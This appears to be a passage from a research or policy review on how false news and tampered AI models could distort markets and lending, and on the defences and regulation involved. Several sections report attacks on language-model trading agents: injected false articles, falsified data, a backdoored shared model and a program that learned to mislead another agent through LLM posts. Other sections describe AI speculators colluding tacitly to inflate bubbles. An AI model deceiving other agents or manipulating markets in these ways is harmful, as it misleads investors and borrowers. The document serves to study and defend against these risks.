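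Borrowing, or leverage, is the usual reason. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money and borrows $300 million to hold $400 million of shares. Its lender requires the fund's own money to be at least a quarter of the total. If the shares fall by 10% to $360 million, the fund has $60 million of its own after subtracting the debt, which is only a sixth of the total. The lender makes a margin call, a demand for more money or a smaller position. If the fund has no spare cash, it must sell $120 million of shares, a third of its holding, to make its $60 million a quarter of the total again. If the price recovers an hour later, the fund will not regain its losses on the shares it sold.

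Its sales also push the price down further, which may trigger margin calls at other funds. If every 1% fall leads to forced sales that cause another fall of k%, the total fall is

first fall × (1 + k + k² + …) = first fall ÷ (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. With k = 0.5, a 2% fall caused by a false story becomes 4%. With k = 0.8, it becomes 10%. A liquid market with little borrowing has a k close to zero, so a hoax that does no damage in a calm month could be dangerous when investors have borrowed heavily.

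Automatic rules can have the same effect without any lender. A stop-loss order sells a holding once the price drops to a chosen level. When Wang and Saxena gave 400 simulated agents stop-losses at 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each round of sales set off the next. Real investors choose different levels, which would weaken this effect. The crash of October 1987 is a precedent. Institutions were managing $60–90 billion of shares under formulas that called for selling as prices fell, and the Dow lost 22.6% in one day. It took almost two years to regain its earlier peak.

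Kohli finds that automated risk limits matter more for market-wide falls than whether agents share a model. Agents with similar opinions mostly move money from one share to another, whereas risk limits make them sell everything together. When Kohli replayed the real price movements of early 2020 with AI agents managing 10% of the market, the fall was 8.6 percentage points deeper. In replays of the slower declines of 2008 and 2022, the market fell no further than it had in reality, because the agents sold early and began buying back before the bottom. These replays contained no false news, so they show how agents might amplify a shock rather than how likely a hoax is to start one.

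A brief price change can also have lasting effects if contracts use that price. Mutual funds trade with their investors at the day's closing prices, and some derivatives pay out based on the price at a set time. A false story that moves a share price for two minutes may be harmless at 11 a.m., but at 3:58 p.m., just before the close, it would transfer money between investors who never read it. Exchanges can cancel some trades, and in 2010 they cancelled more than 20,000. But they cancelled only trades more than 60% away from earlier prices, so someone who sold at half the earlier price could not undo the sale.

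Repeated manipulation also harms the market gradually. If market makers keep losing money to people who know that a false story is coming, they will widen the gap between their buying and selling prices, and every investor will pay more to trade. Higher costs reduce trading, and a thinner market is easier to manipulate again. Software may be able to carry out this kind of manipulation repeatedly. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment in which a trading program controlled a language model that posted on a simulated social network. The trading program learned to mislead a second program that traded on the mood of the posts, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

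### Speculators who exploit trend-followers

Arbitrage depends on informed traders choosing to correct a wrong price, but they may make more money by first pushing it further from its true value. Research by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji suggests that AI speculators could learn to do this together. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes the simulations.

Each speculator is a program that keeps a table of the estimated profit from every action in every situation and updates it after trying different actions. None of them is a language model. In an early version, the programs learned to trade less aggressively on their information, much as members of a cartel hold back production to keep prices high. This raised their profits and made the market less liquid, which would increase the impact of any false story.

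The researchers then gave the programs the ability to plan and added trend-followers, who buy when a price has been rising. After the asset's value really increased, the speculators bought until the price was well above what the asset was worth. The trend-followers kept buying, and the speculators sold to them before the price came back down. The speculators did not communicate with each other, so a law that requires an agreement or an intention to collude might not apply to them.

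Dou (2026) explains in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* why such cooperation should be difficult. Once the price is far too high, each speculator is tempted to sell before the others. If the bubble never grows large, the others have little means of punishing a speculator who stops cooperating. The programs overcame both problems by learning rules tied to particular price levels. The strategy emerged when trend-following was strong and the arbitrageurs who might have stopped it had limited money to trade with.

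Goldstein argues that these experiments carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because being in a laboratory doesn't change how an algorithm behaves. Even if so, the results may not carry over fully, because a simulated market gives the algorithm unlimited practice under fixed rules, while real competitors and conditions change before it could learn as much.

The finding matters for false information because AI trading agents can follow trends, as the one that Wang and Saxena attacked did. If one false story made thousands of similar agents buy, speculators who knew it was false could profit in two ways. They could sell at once, which would correct the price, or buy first and sell later, which would make the bubble larger. No simulation has put such agents and speculators in the same market, so it is unclear which strategy would win.

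## Which defences work, and what do they miss?

A firm can block a false story before it reaches the model, check it while the model is processing the evidence, or limit the resulting trade. Researchers have tested defences at all three stages, but mostly on one system at a time and with simulated money.

### Checking the source

The simplest defence is to accept information only from known publishers. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested this on a small language model that reads news and estimates the probability of future events. For each question, they added five false articles to an archive of 17.4 million real ones. 74% of the forecasts that had disagreed with the false articles crossed 50% to agree with them. When the system accepted only the archive's 2,000 most frequent publishers, false articles from other websites had no measurable effect, and ordinary forecasts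 were as accurate as before.

Such a list costs little, but it protects a firm only if the publisher's name is genuine. The model changed its forecasts just as much when the articles were labelled as coming from an obscure website as when they were labelled as coming from a major news agency. The firm therefore has to verify the publisher before the text reaches the model, for example with a digital signature.

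A genuine publisher can still pass on false news. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. The hoaxes had spread through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, so checking the source's name would probably not have caught any of them. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena propose that an agent act only on claims the company itself has signed, such as an official filing. This would stop the agent from trading on an invented takeover bid, but it would also make the agent trade later than its rivals on real takeover talks, because early reports of those are also unsigned.

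Few trading systems seem to check their inputs. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, examined 26 AI systems for trading options, including eight that brokers provide. None authenticated the sources of its text or compared its market data with a second supplier's.

### Comparing independent feeds

A second feed helps only as far as its errors are independent of the first. Suppose that each feed has a chance p of carrying a particular false report, and that the second feed copies a share s of its stories from the first without checking them. The chance that both carry the false report is

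p × [s + (1 − s)p]

If each feed has a one in 1,000 chance of carrying a false story and the feeds are fully independent, the chance that both carry it is one in a million. If the second feed copies half its stories from the first, the chance is about one in 2,000, so paying for the second feed only halves the risk. Five websites repeating one press release provide no more confirmation than one website does.

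Waiting for confirmation also delays the agent's response to some true stories. If each of two feeds independently carries 90% of true stories within five minutes, both will have carried only 81% by then, and the agent will be late on the other 19%.

Wang and Saxena simulated the effect of a second source on a market of 400 agents, but did not test truly separate feeds on a trading agent. In the simulation, a false headline lowered the price by over 9%, and requiring a second source reduced the fall to 0.1%. But when the check failed for a random half of the agents, as it might if a second outlet copied the first, the price still fell by 5% or more in 88% of runs.

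Lu and Zhang tried a related method that needs no second supplier. Their system made a separate forecast from each article and took the median. With one false article, the share of forecasts that switched sides fell from 56% to 18%, close to what random variation alone produced. With five false articles, the share was still 52%, because the false articles often outnumbered the real ones. The method also made ordinary forecasts more accurate, so a firm might adopt it even if it weren't worried about attacks.

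### Testing data against what the model knows

A model can also compare the data it receives with what it learned in training. In *Sell Me This Stock*, this comparison caught nearly all the false market data that a simple self-check had missed, but the advice did not improve. The agent identified the tampering and still made the recommendation.

An alarm inside the model is therefore not enough, and the firm needs separate software that blocks the recommendation or sends it to a person when the alarm goes off. Knowledge from training is also limited. The training data may show that a famous car maker's shares are volatile, but it can't include today's price or the risks of a company that listed last week.

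In *AgentDrift*, an earlier version of the same study, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) considered checking the data against a trusted copy. The check caught every case in which falsified data inverted the risk scores. It missed errors small enough to fall within its tolerance, which still changed the recommendations 61% as much as the inverted scores did. It also missed slanted headlines, because they contained no wrong numbers. A firm could tighten the tolerance, but it would get more false alarms because honest data vendors also disagree about how risky a share is.

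Wu and colleagues also show that a quality score could reveal the manipulation if it gave no credit for unsuitable shares. Scored this way, quality fell to between 51% and 74% of its normal level, while the usual score barely moved. But the researchers knew the true risk scores, and a firm that calculated this measure from the corrupted feed would still see nothing wrong.

### A larger model or a team of agents

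A firm that rents a model can easily upgrade it, but upgrading gave only partial protection in Wang and Saxena's tests. Moving from GPT-4o-mini to the larger GPT-4o cut the success rate of five strong attacks from 65% to 44%. GPT-4o caught contradictions in its input but still accepted most invented hard facts. GPT-5 resisted those facts more often, but it accepted made-up indicators, which GPT-4o had rejected, in 60% of cases. A firm would therefore have to repeat its tests after every upgrade.

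Dividing the work among several agents can give more protection, depending on how they are connected. Wang and Saxena tested false information on eight stocks, with 200 attacked runs for each arrangement. A single agent changed its decision in 75% of runs. The best arrangement cut this to 9%. It had three analyst agents separately assess the company's finances, share price and news sentiment, then an aggregator compared their reports and sent a summary to a trader agent. When the three analysts instead debated for two rounds before the trader decided, the rate was 74%, because the debate made all three appear to agree on the false story.

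Even with the aggregator, the false story turned up in some agent's work in every run, but the trader received a hedged summary and usually didn't act on it. A team that hardly ever traded would also have looked safe, so the researchers compared each team's decisions with those it made on clean news. The aggregator's figure barely changed, and the debate's rose to 84%. However, clean news led to a trade in only one of the eight stocks, so it is hard to tell whether the aggregator was a little too passive.

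Na and colleagues found no arrangement that was reliably safe. With GPT-4.1, attacks meant to trigger a purchase succeeded 29% to 48% of the time against the teams they tested, compared with 70% against a single agent. Majority voting among three analysts blocked almost all false news meant to make the team sell, but false news meant to make it buy succeeded 44% of the time, often because an honest analyst already wanted to buy and one misled analyst completed the majority. When two analysts were misled, it succeeded 69% of the time. The ranking of the arrangements also changed with a different model.

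These results partly conflict with Wang and Saxena's. In Na and colleagues' tests, a central decision-maker that combined the analysts' reports was often the weakest arrangement, while Wang and Saxena's central aggregator was the strongest. This may be because Wang and Saxena's aggregator passed a cautious summary to a separate trader instead of making the decision itself. Either way, a firm can't assume its agents are safe because of how they are arranged.

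Sua and colleagues got good results by making disagreement between agents explicit. Under a stream of negative posts, a single agent lost 5 to 6 percentage points of return over the month. Teams with separate coordinators for the optimistic and pessimistic cases lost at most 1.3 points, and teams whose coordinators compared the analysts in pairs lost about the same. The designs ranked in roughly the same order with a second model. But the attacker never adapted to the defence. The test also covered only one month, in which Apple's shares rose, so a team that was slow to react to bad news would have done well even if the news had been true.

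### The cost of blocking real news

A filter that blocked every news item would reduce the attack success rate to zero, so the attack success rate means little without the false-positive rate, which is the share of genuine items that the defence blocks.

Suppose, as before, that one in 100 dramatic reports is false, and that a filter blocks 90% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. Out of 10,000 reports, it blocks 90 false ones and 495 true ones. The filter benefits the firm only if acting on a false report costs the firm, on average, more than 5.5 times what it earns by acting on a true one. That may well hold for a pension fund, which loses little by waiting an hour. It's less likely to hold for a fund that makes its money by trading on news, which will be tempted to loosen the filter.

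Lu and Zhang tested a filter that looks for signs of machine-written text, set so that it would wrongly remove 5% of real articles. It removed all the false articles in the first test but missed most of them when their style changed. Style is also a poor guide to truth because honest news outlets use AI to write too.

Tuning a system for normal conditions can make it easier to manipulate. Lu and Zhang's most accurate forecaster used cautious instructions and kept only the most relevant articles. False articles shifted its forecasts slightly more than those of the basic version, because the stricter selection discarded real articles at a higher rate than false ones.

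Wang and Saxena argue that researchers should compare defences at the same false-positive rate and show how both rates change as the defence becomes stricter. They put the aggregator's false-positive rate at about zero, but that figure comes from ordinary news feeds, not from genuine reports of arrests or takeovers. A trader that ignores a false report of an arrest because nobody has confirmed it may ignore a true one for the same reason. The aggregator's 9% is the best result in these tests, but its false-positive rate on the most important news is unknown.

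### Limiting the order

A firm that can't tell whether a story is true can still limit how much it trades on it. Wang and Saxena suggest requiring more evidence for larger trades, so that no single unconfirmed story could change a portfolio by more than a set fraction.

The study whose agent made a $16,000 trade did not test a cap on trades based on unconfirmed news. By a rough calculation, a cap at 5% of buying power would have cut that trade to $1,000, and the orders of 10,000 such agents from $160 million to $10 million. Under the square-root law of price impact, orders one-sixteenth as large move the price a quarter as far. The cap would also cut trades on true news to one-sixteenth of their size until someone confirmed the news.

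A limit on the size of an order does not always limit the loss. A put option gives its holder the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price. Suppose a trader sells a put with a fixed price of $100, buys another at $95 as protection, and receives a net $1 a share. The most the trader can lose is ($5 − $1) × 100 = $400. Without the protective put, and with the same $1 a share in income, the maximum loss is $9,900, even though the trader has sold the same number of puts. Of the 22 options systems that could place orders, ten enforced some limit outside the model before trading, but only four calculated and enforced a maximum loss.

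Limits outside the model worked well in Wang and Saxena's simulated market. One froze new orders for ten minutes after the price fell unusually sharply within a minute. Another capped each agent's position and stopped it trading once it had lost 3%. The table shows the average largest price fall, in per cent, with 400 agents that followed DeepSeek's behaviour.

| Control | False headline | Large ordinary sale | Crash that began elsewhere |
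|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents with no controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Second source required | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Position and loss limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Order freeze | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

Requiring a second source was the best defence against the false headline but did nothing when agents were reacting to prices. The order freeze helped in all three cases, and it works without any check on whether a story is true. It also helped after true news. When the share's real value fell by 8%, agents without controls pushed the price about 10% below the new value, whereas with the freeze and the limits the price ended within 0.1% of that value.

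In an hour with no shock, the freeze falsely halted the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the more active Gemini agents 2.4 times. Every agent in the simulation had the same controls, but a real firm that adopted them alone would bear the full cost of its false halts, while much of the benefit would go to other investors.

### Human approval

Of the 26 options systems, 17 could trade without a mandatory human step. Adding one would slow trading, and the person might not be able to judge the order. An options trade may depend on implied volatility, a measure of expected price swings that a formula derives from the option's price. Nobody can check that figure from a share price chart, and the agent usually gets it already calculated from a data tool.

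Some confirmation steps involve no second opinion. The broker tastytrade requires an agent to make a trial run of an order before placing it, but the same agent requests the trial and uses the approval. This can catch an inconsistent order but not a manipulated one. A person with a separate source of prices and news would add more protection, at least on large trades, where a delay of a few minutes does relatively little harm. How many manipulated trades such a person would catch is unknown, because these experiments tested only the software, not the people supervising it.

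### Auditing a supplier's software

Most firms rely on their suppliers' assurances, which may describe the software inaccurately. Wang and Saxena compared seven academic trading systems with the papers that described them. Their ratings of the code and the paper agreed on 39 of 63 points. Where the ratings differed, the code usually looked safer, often because the prototype couldn't place orders at all. But four of the seven systems lacked a component that their paper or documentation described, so an auditor who read only the documents would have approved protections that did not exist. One of the four lacked both the risk-control agent and the stop-loss described in its paper.

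Reading code requires skilled people. Wang and Saxena had both human experts and a language model rate the published designs, and the model disagreed with the experts on 53% of the judgements.

A firm can also test a supplier's model without seeing its code. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) proposes giving an agent two mirrored sets of five documents and measuring how far six of its decisions change. A large change is a sign that one-sided evidence can easily sway the agent. This kind of test would probably miss a backdoor, because the auditor doesn't know the trigger.

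An audit covers only the version the auditor saw. The tampered updates from SolarWinds and LiteLLM both came through the supplier's own release system, so checking that they came from the supplier would not have caught them. Waiting a day before installing would have avoided the tampered versions of LiteLLM, which were available only briefly, but not SolarWinds' code, which stayed hidden for months. Waiting also leaves known security flaws open for longer.

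### When several vendors help

In Kohli's simulations, using several vendors limited the harm from one corrupted supplier but not from a false signal that reached them all. Similarly, in Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a shared false headline caused a fall of at least 5% in 92% of runs, whether the 200 agents were divided among three companies' models or all followed DeepSeek.

Mixing the models helped when the trouble began with prices. In the crash that started elsewhere, 400 mixed agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.8%, while DeepSeek alone deepened it to 17.3%. The mixed group did less damage because one of the three models did not sell in response to falling prices alone. Diversity helps when the models respond differently to the event, and the number of vendors doesn't show whether they will.

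Variety in agents' decision schedules and investment styles may matter more. When 400 agents made decisions at widely different intervals, the false headline caused a crash in 13% of runs instead of all of them, because their orders no longer arrived together. Among 200 agents, different investment styles cut the crash rate from 92% to 4%. Both kinds of variety raised the number of agents needed for the headline to cause crashes reliably, but nearly every run still crashed with 600 agents on different schedules or 400 with different styles.

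### Seeing a shift that many firms share

A lender whose scores suddenly become too harsh would normally notice applicants leaving for its rivals. If its rivals' scores have shifted in the same way, applicants have nowhere better to go, and the lender loses that warning. Similarly, an asset manager that checks its valuations against other managers' will miss a shift that affects them all in the same way. Tests on a firm's own outputs can show that they have changed, but not whether the cause is an attack, a recession or a different mix of customers.

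Pooling lenders' data could help reveal tampering, but less so when their approval rates rise and fall together. Suppose tampering lowers the approval rate at each of ten lenders by 3 percentage points, and each lender's rate normally varies by about 3 points from month to month. No single lender would think the fall unusual. If the normal variations were independent, the average of all ten would vary by only 0.95 points, and the fall would be more than three times that. But the economy affects all lenders together. With a correlation of 0.3, the average varies by 1.8 points, so the fall is less than twice the normal variation and no longer stands out.

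Comparing the ten lenders with ten similar ones that do not use the suspect supplier would remove much of the economy's effect. The gap between the two groups would normally vary by about 1.1 points, so a 3-point difference would be worth investigating. This comparison requires knowing which lenders use which supplier, and it would be impossible if every lender used the same one.

Incident reports would help in a different way, by letting one alert firm warn the others. If each of 20 firms has a 5% chance of noticing an altered output, the chance that at least one notices is

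1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

That assumes the firms use different checks. If they all run the same test, they will probably all miss the same fault. The report must also arrive quickly and name the product, the version and the time. In the Equifax case, lenders reportedly did not hear about the error until weeks after it was fixed.

Exchanges and brokers can watch the orders of many firms at once. A broker that hosts thousands of trading agents could see them all selling one share within minutes, and could check which news item they had read. True news produces the same pattern, so an automatic block would have the same false-positive problem as a news filter. The pattern would be safer as a reason to check the story and, later, to find out who had bet against the share before the story appeared. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well pooled reports or market surveillance would detect manipulated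 AI advice. Credit would be harder to watch than shares, because refused loans leave no public record of orders and prices.

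## Who oversees the parts that many institutions share?

A regulator can compare lenders that use a suspect supplier with lenders that don't only if it can find out which lenders use it. Financial regulators have wide powers over banks, brokers and advisers, but much narrower powers over the companies that supply those firms' models.

Suppose an AI company rents one model to twenty lenders, which use it to assess household loan applications. The company's public chatbot runs on the same model. An attacker uses a stolen key to alter the model. For six weeks, it overstates the risk of lending to sound borrowers, and the chatbot recommends a small company whose shares the attacker has bought. Market-abuse law applies to the attacker, model-risk and conduct rules apply to the lenders, and supplier oversight and AI law may apply to the AI company.

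### The attacker

In the UK and the EU, market-abuse rules ban deception that is likely to affect a share's price. They also ban spreading false information about a share if the person knew, or should have known, that it was false. Someone who altered a chatbot to promote shares they had just bought would almost certainly break these rules. The AI company would also have spread the false recommendation, but it would be liable only if it knew or should have known that the recommendation was false. The main American rule against securities fraud is similar, but the authorities must show that the person acted intentionally or recklessly.

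These laws protect people who buy the share, but not borrowers. A household's car loan isn't a traded financial instrument, so altering credit scores isn't market abuse, no matter how many lenders use the scores. Prosecutors would have to rely on fraud and computer-crime laws.

British and European brokers must report suspicious orders, and one of them might notice that someone had bought heavily just before the recommendations began. But the broker would see only the trades, not the altered model, and convicting the attacker years later wouldn't help a family that couldn't get a loan.

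### The lenders

British lenders remain responsible for AI services that other companies supply. Under the Consumer Duty, a lender must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a named executive must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area. If a bank uses its own models to calculate its capital requirements, the Bank of England also expects it to check all its important models, including those it buys.

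These duties apply to each firm separately. Each of the twenty lenders might have tested the model before buying it and seen nothing odd in its approval rates since. Every executive could then have taken reasonable steps even though all twenty lenders were refusing sound borrowers. Mills accepts that no single firm may be able to deal fully with a failure at a shared provider.

EU consumer-credit rules that took effect on November 20, 2026 let applicants ask for a person to review an automated credit assessment. The review would help against a manipulated score only if the reviewer had other evidence.

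In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators replaced the model-risk guidance that US banks had followed since 2011. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and older kinds of AI but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators considered too new and fast-changing. It therefore applies to a gradient-boosted credit score but not to a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements. Banks must still operate safely whatever technology they use. US lenders must also tell refused applicants the main reasons for the decision, but in the imagined case those reasons would come from the altered model.

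### The supplier

A lender can inspect its supplier only if the contract allows it. Under Britain's critical third-party regime, regulators directly oversee the services a supplier provides to the financial sector once the Treasury has designated that supplier. The Treasury can do so if the supplier's failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The regime can cover AI companies, but in January 2026, a year after it began, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. A company that served only twenty medium-sized lenders might never meet the test for designation.

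Britain's resilience rules for firms also fit availability risk better than integrity risk. A firm must identify its important services and decide how long customers and markets could tolerate a disruption to each. A lender might set that limit at two days without credit decisions. In the imagined case the lenders never stop making decisions, so by this measure there is no disruption. A firm can add other measures, such as the number of wrong decisions, but it can count those only after discovering they are wrong.

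The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers damage to data integrity as well as outages. Financial firms must keep a register of their technology contracts, which should help supervisors find the twenty lenders. Firms must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. In the imagined case, however, the lenders might not become aware of anything for six weeks.

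DORA also lets the EU's financial supervisory authorities designate critical suppliers and oversee them directly. In November 2025 they designated the first 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the data company Bloomberg. None is a specialist AI developer, although the cloud companies sell access to many developers' models.

The authorities can inspect a critical supplier and recommend changes. If the supplier ignores the recommendations, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using the service. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, that would be at most €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months.

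American bank regulators can examine companies that perform certain services for banks, but the US has no comparable system for designating critical AI suppliers. Suppliers must warn their bank customers of a security incident likely to disrupt or degrade a service for four hours or more. It is debatable whether a service is "degraded" when its model responds normally but gives altered answers.

### Credit scoring and advice under the EU's AI Act

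The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless they are used to detect fraud. The provider of such a system must test its accuracy, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Where appropriate, the provider must also guard against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to cause mistakes.

These duties fit the imagined case unusually well, but they don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to December 2, 2027. Even then, they won't cover credit scores for companies, because this category includes only assessments of individuals.

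If the AI company sells its model specifically for credit scoring, it is the provider. But if each lender turns a general-purpose model into a credit-scoring system, each lender probably becomes a provider. Twenty lenders would then each assess their own system separately, although all twenty systems were built on the same altered model.

Other parts of the Act already apply to the AI company. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must protect them against cyber attacks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, and it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal. If the altered model qualifies, using these powers is probably the most direct way in the EU to stop it for all its users at once.

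The Act doesn't class investment advice as high-risk. It generally requires chatbots to make clear that users are dealing with a machine, but it doesn't require a recommendation to suit the person who receives it. That duty comes from EU investment law and applies to licensed firms, whether a person or a program gives the advice.

### When a chatbot gives the advice

A company needs the FCA's authorisation only if it carries out certain activities as a business, such as recommending investments to a particular person. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably be inside it. If a broker's assistant and a public chatbot ran on the same model, a saver could get the same bad recommendation from both, but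 the FCA's rules would protect them only if they got it from the broker.

American rules leave similar doubt. Registered investment advisers, including robo-advisers, must act in their clients' best interest under a 1940 law. Since 2020, brokers have had a similar duty when they recommend investments to retail customers. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed extra rules on conflicts of interest in the use of predictive software, but it withdrew them in June 2025, so only the older duties are in force.

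The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone who is paid to advise others on securities as a business. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that the Act didn't cover publishers of impersonal investment newsletters. A chatbot's answer can be highly personal, which makes it less like a newsletter, but its developer can argue that it sells general-purpose software. It is still unclear whether that argument would succeed.

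### Who would notice, report, stop and pay

The table applies British rules to the imagined case and assumes that the Treasury has not designated the AI company.

| Task | Altered credit decisions | Altered chatbot advice |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Each lender, by monitoring its own results | The AI company, though no financial rule requires it to look |
| Report | Lenders to their regulators; the AI company to lenders if their contracts require it | Brokers that see suspicious trades |
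| Stop | Each lender for itself, or the AI company for everyone | The AI company |
| Compensate | Lenders first, who may then claim from the AI company | Possibly nobody |

Only the AI company can quickly stop the damage everywhere, yet it has the fewest duties. It would have strong commercial reasons to act once it knew about the problem, but Equifax was reportedly slow to warn lenders, and Moody's left a known error uncorrected.

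Compensating borrowers would be difficult even if the lender were willing. A person who overpaid can get the difference back, but someone who was refused a loan has to show what they lost by not having it. The lender might not recover much from the supplier either. Suppose each lender pays £200,000 a year for the model and its contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees. If putting things right costs each lender £1 million, the twenty lenders together would spend £20 million and recover at most £4 million.

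Savers who followed the chatbot would be worse off. Mills notes that consumer protection law may help in some cases, but general-purpose chatbots are outside the formal complaints system for financial services. Only 40% of consumers in the FCA's survey recognised this. New EU product-liability rules, which apply from December 9, 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as these.

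### What supervisors can see

In early 2025 the FSB asked its members how they monitor AI. It received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation, and published the results that October. A large majority of respondents collected data on AI adoption, mostly through surveys, though their definitions of AI differed. Most of these exercises were voluntary for firms, and many were only occasional.

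Few authorities collected data on AI-related market correlations, which would show whether AI was making firms act alike. Many asked firms about AI from outside suppliers, but only a few asked how important each system was, and only a few asked firms to rank the danger of herding and shared models against AI's other risks. Such rankings would be opinions, since a bank can't observe how closely its decisions match its rivals'.

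The survey is nearly two years old, and monitoring may have improved since. British regulators, for instance, now ask firms how important their AI systems are and who supplies them. But supervisors couldn't tell from a count of systems by supplier that twenty lenders had all begun refusing the same people. They would need the lenders' decisions, broken down by date and model version.

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published 12 draft sound practices for adopting AI for public comment. Nothing the FSB publishes is legally binding. Mills observes that international bodies are producing early guidance on AI but are not yet trying to set comprehensive standards.

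### The Mills Review's case for looking beyond single firms

The Mills Review, published in July 2026, argues that AI turns problems inside firms into problems for the whole system. When many firms use the same few models, they are exposed to the same faults. Automation lets the harm spread before anyone intervenes, and the models' complexity makes the harm hard to see. Supervisors who look at one firm at a time would miss these risks, so Mills wants them to map shared dependencies, monitor correlations between firms and test how systems behave together.

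Mills nevertheless concludes that the existing framework is sound. The firms and other organisations that responded to the review asked for clearer guidance on applying the framework to AI, not for changes to it.

The review's analysis suggests this conclusion is a little generous. For each set of rules, the review estimates how much autonomy AI can have before the rules come under strain. The Senior Managers Regime works well until AI starts preparing actions for people to authorise. But the resilience rules already face growing complexity when people use AI only as a tool, because firms depend on the same few providers. In the imagined case, the twenty lenders would still share the altered model even if a human underwriter approved or refused every loan.

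The review recommends that authorities agree in advance how to respond to an AI failure that affects several firms, and rehearse that response. It also recommends that the FCA build its own capacity to assess AI models, instead of relying only on what firms and developers say about them. The FCA would publish what it learned but would not certify models, so a lender couldn't treat a model as officially approved.

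### The FCA's response

On October 19, 2026, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said the regulator was building six of the review's seven recommendations into its current work. She said major incident reporting should cover near misses as well as significant AI failures. That would help in the imagined case, because a lender that caught the fault in testing could alert the other nineteen. EconoTimes reports that Rusu also asked AI providers for clear disclaimers on financial information and advice but set no deadline. A disclaimer may make savers more careful, but it can't reveal that someone has altered the model.

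The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on the same day. They cover consumer outcomes, governance and resilience, and add no new requirements. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, reports that they include a warning about depending too heavily on AI suppliers. A lender can act on that warning by arranging a backup, but its own records don't show how many rivals depend on the same supplier.

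In November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. This extends the regulator's influence, but the FCA still has limited enforcement powers over companies outside its remit.

### New powers or existing rules?

The Mills review makes the most detailed case for new powers. It suggests that the FCA ask the government for stronger powers under the critical third-party regime, which covers only suppliers that matter to the whole system. It also proposes giving the FCA direct power to regulate specific activities without requiring full authorisation. The FCA and other sector regulators would also get direct powers under the consumer and competition law that the Competition and Markets Authority now enforces. The review first calls for a study, finished by early January 2027, of how people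 use general-purpose chatbots for financial decisions.

Some in the industry support extending the rules to AI companies because those companies increasingly compete with regulated firms. PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and financial advisers, welcomed the Mills Review's attention to the boundary of regulation and to a level playing field, according to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in mills Review*. Extending the rules could also be more efficient, because one well-informed supervisor could examine a model once, whereas twenty lenders now have to examine it separately, each with limited access.

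The FCA has long said it will not write rules specifically for AI. Its chair, Ashley Alder, says in International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase of AI-driven change* that relying on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime has been critical to keeping pace with change. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models in well under a year, so detailed rules written for one generation of models could soon be out of date. Existing rules also make clear who is responsible. If a supervisor examined the shared model directly, lenders might check it less carefully themselves, and a backdoor the supervisor missed would then reach all of them.

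Relying on existing rules also has a drawback. Firms have found it hard to work out how general principles apply to new uses of AI, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), and the Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* shows that the financial industry is divided over such guidance. Some of the lobby group's members wanted non-binding worked examples, while others wanted further clarification only where there was evidence of a problem.

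The Bank of England's position is less settled. Its deputy governor Sarah Breeden has warned that regulators must keep asking whether rules that don't single out any technology are still enough as AI improves, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*.

In the imagined case, the existing rules work best where a lender can discover and correct its own mistake, and worst where only the supplier knows what changed and which customers received it. Requiring widely used suppliers to keep a list of their financial customers and report altered outputs promptly would fill much of that gap without anyone having to approve models in advance. This would cost less than full supervision, but it would still depend on the supplier noticing the attack.

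No country could close the gap in oversight alone. Firms told the Mills Review that they depend on a small group of American models. If an attacker altered one, a British regulator could order British lenders to stop using it within hours, but it might need American cooperation to get evidence held in the United States about what had been changed.
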